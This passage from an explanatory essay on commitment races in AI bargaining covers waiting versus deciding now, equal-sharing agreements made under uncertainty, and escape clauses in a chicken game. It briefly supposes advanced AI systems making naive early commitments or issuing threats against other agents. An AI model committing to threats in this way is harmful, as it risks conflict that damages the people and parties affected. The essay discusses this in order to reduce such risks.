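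Soto doesn't know which pressure would be stronger in training or in competition between many agents. He thinks that even a superintelligent system's decision theory might depend on accidents of its history. If so, developers can't count on competition to produce agents that bargain safely with one another, and they have some reason to influence the outcome themselves.

### What to settle now and what to leave for later

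Some researchers would leave most questions about bargaining to later AI systems, which should understand game theory better than people do today. On this view, developers should focus on safeguards for now and avoid decisions that their successors can't reverse. Kokotajlo considers a related reason not to worry, which he hopes is right but advises against relying on. An AI system foolish enough to commit before thinking, merely because others might do so first, would presumably fall for many other bad arguments for urgent action and so be too incompetent to do much harm.

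One difficulty with waiting is that a system could be excellent at planning, and even at solving problems in which everyone wants the same outcome, without having learned to handle a commitment race. People could also make poor choices about commitments and build them into the first advanced systems before anyone wiser can object. As a modest safeguard, developers could instruct an AI system to be cautious, and to consult people where possible, when a decision depends on disputed questions in decision theory. Soto adds that if developers saw an early system about to make a naive commitment, they could teach it things that are already fairly safe to know, such as how safe Pareto improvements work.

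Waiting can also rule out good agreements. In Forethought's example, two powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or just one. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 100 units. An agreement to share equally would give each of them 5,000, so both should sign while they are uncertain. Once one of them knows it will win, it has no selfish reason to sign. The same is true of the coin toss that Alice and Bob could use to decide who swerves.

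The essay recognises that people who make such agreements early may regret them when they understand more. It suggests that agreements could expire after a fixed time, cover only a limited share, perhaps 10%, of what each party will own, or become void if a later AI model judges that someone misunderstood the terms. It also acknowledges that enforcement is hard, because even if each power installs an AI system to hold itself to the agreement, the other still has to verify that the system does what its owner says.

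An escape clause that lets players cancel any commitment by mutual consent can remove threats while leaving truces intact. Threats lose their force because both players want to cancel a threat once it has failed. But if both have promised to swerve, Bob would refuse to release Alice from her promise so that she can dare, because he would lose half a point. If both players have committed to daring, however, they still have to agree on whose commitment to cancel.
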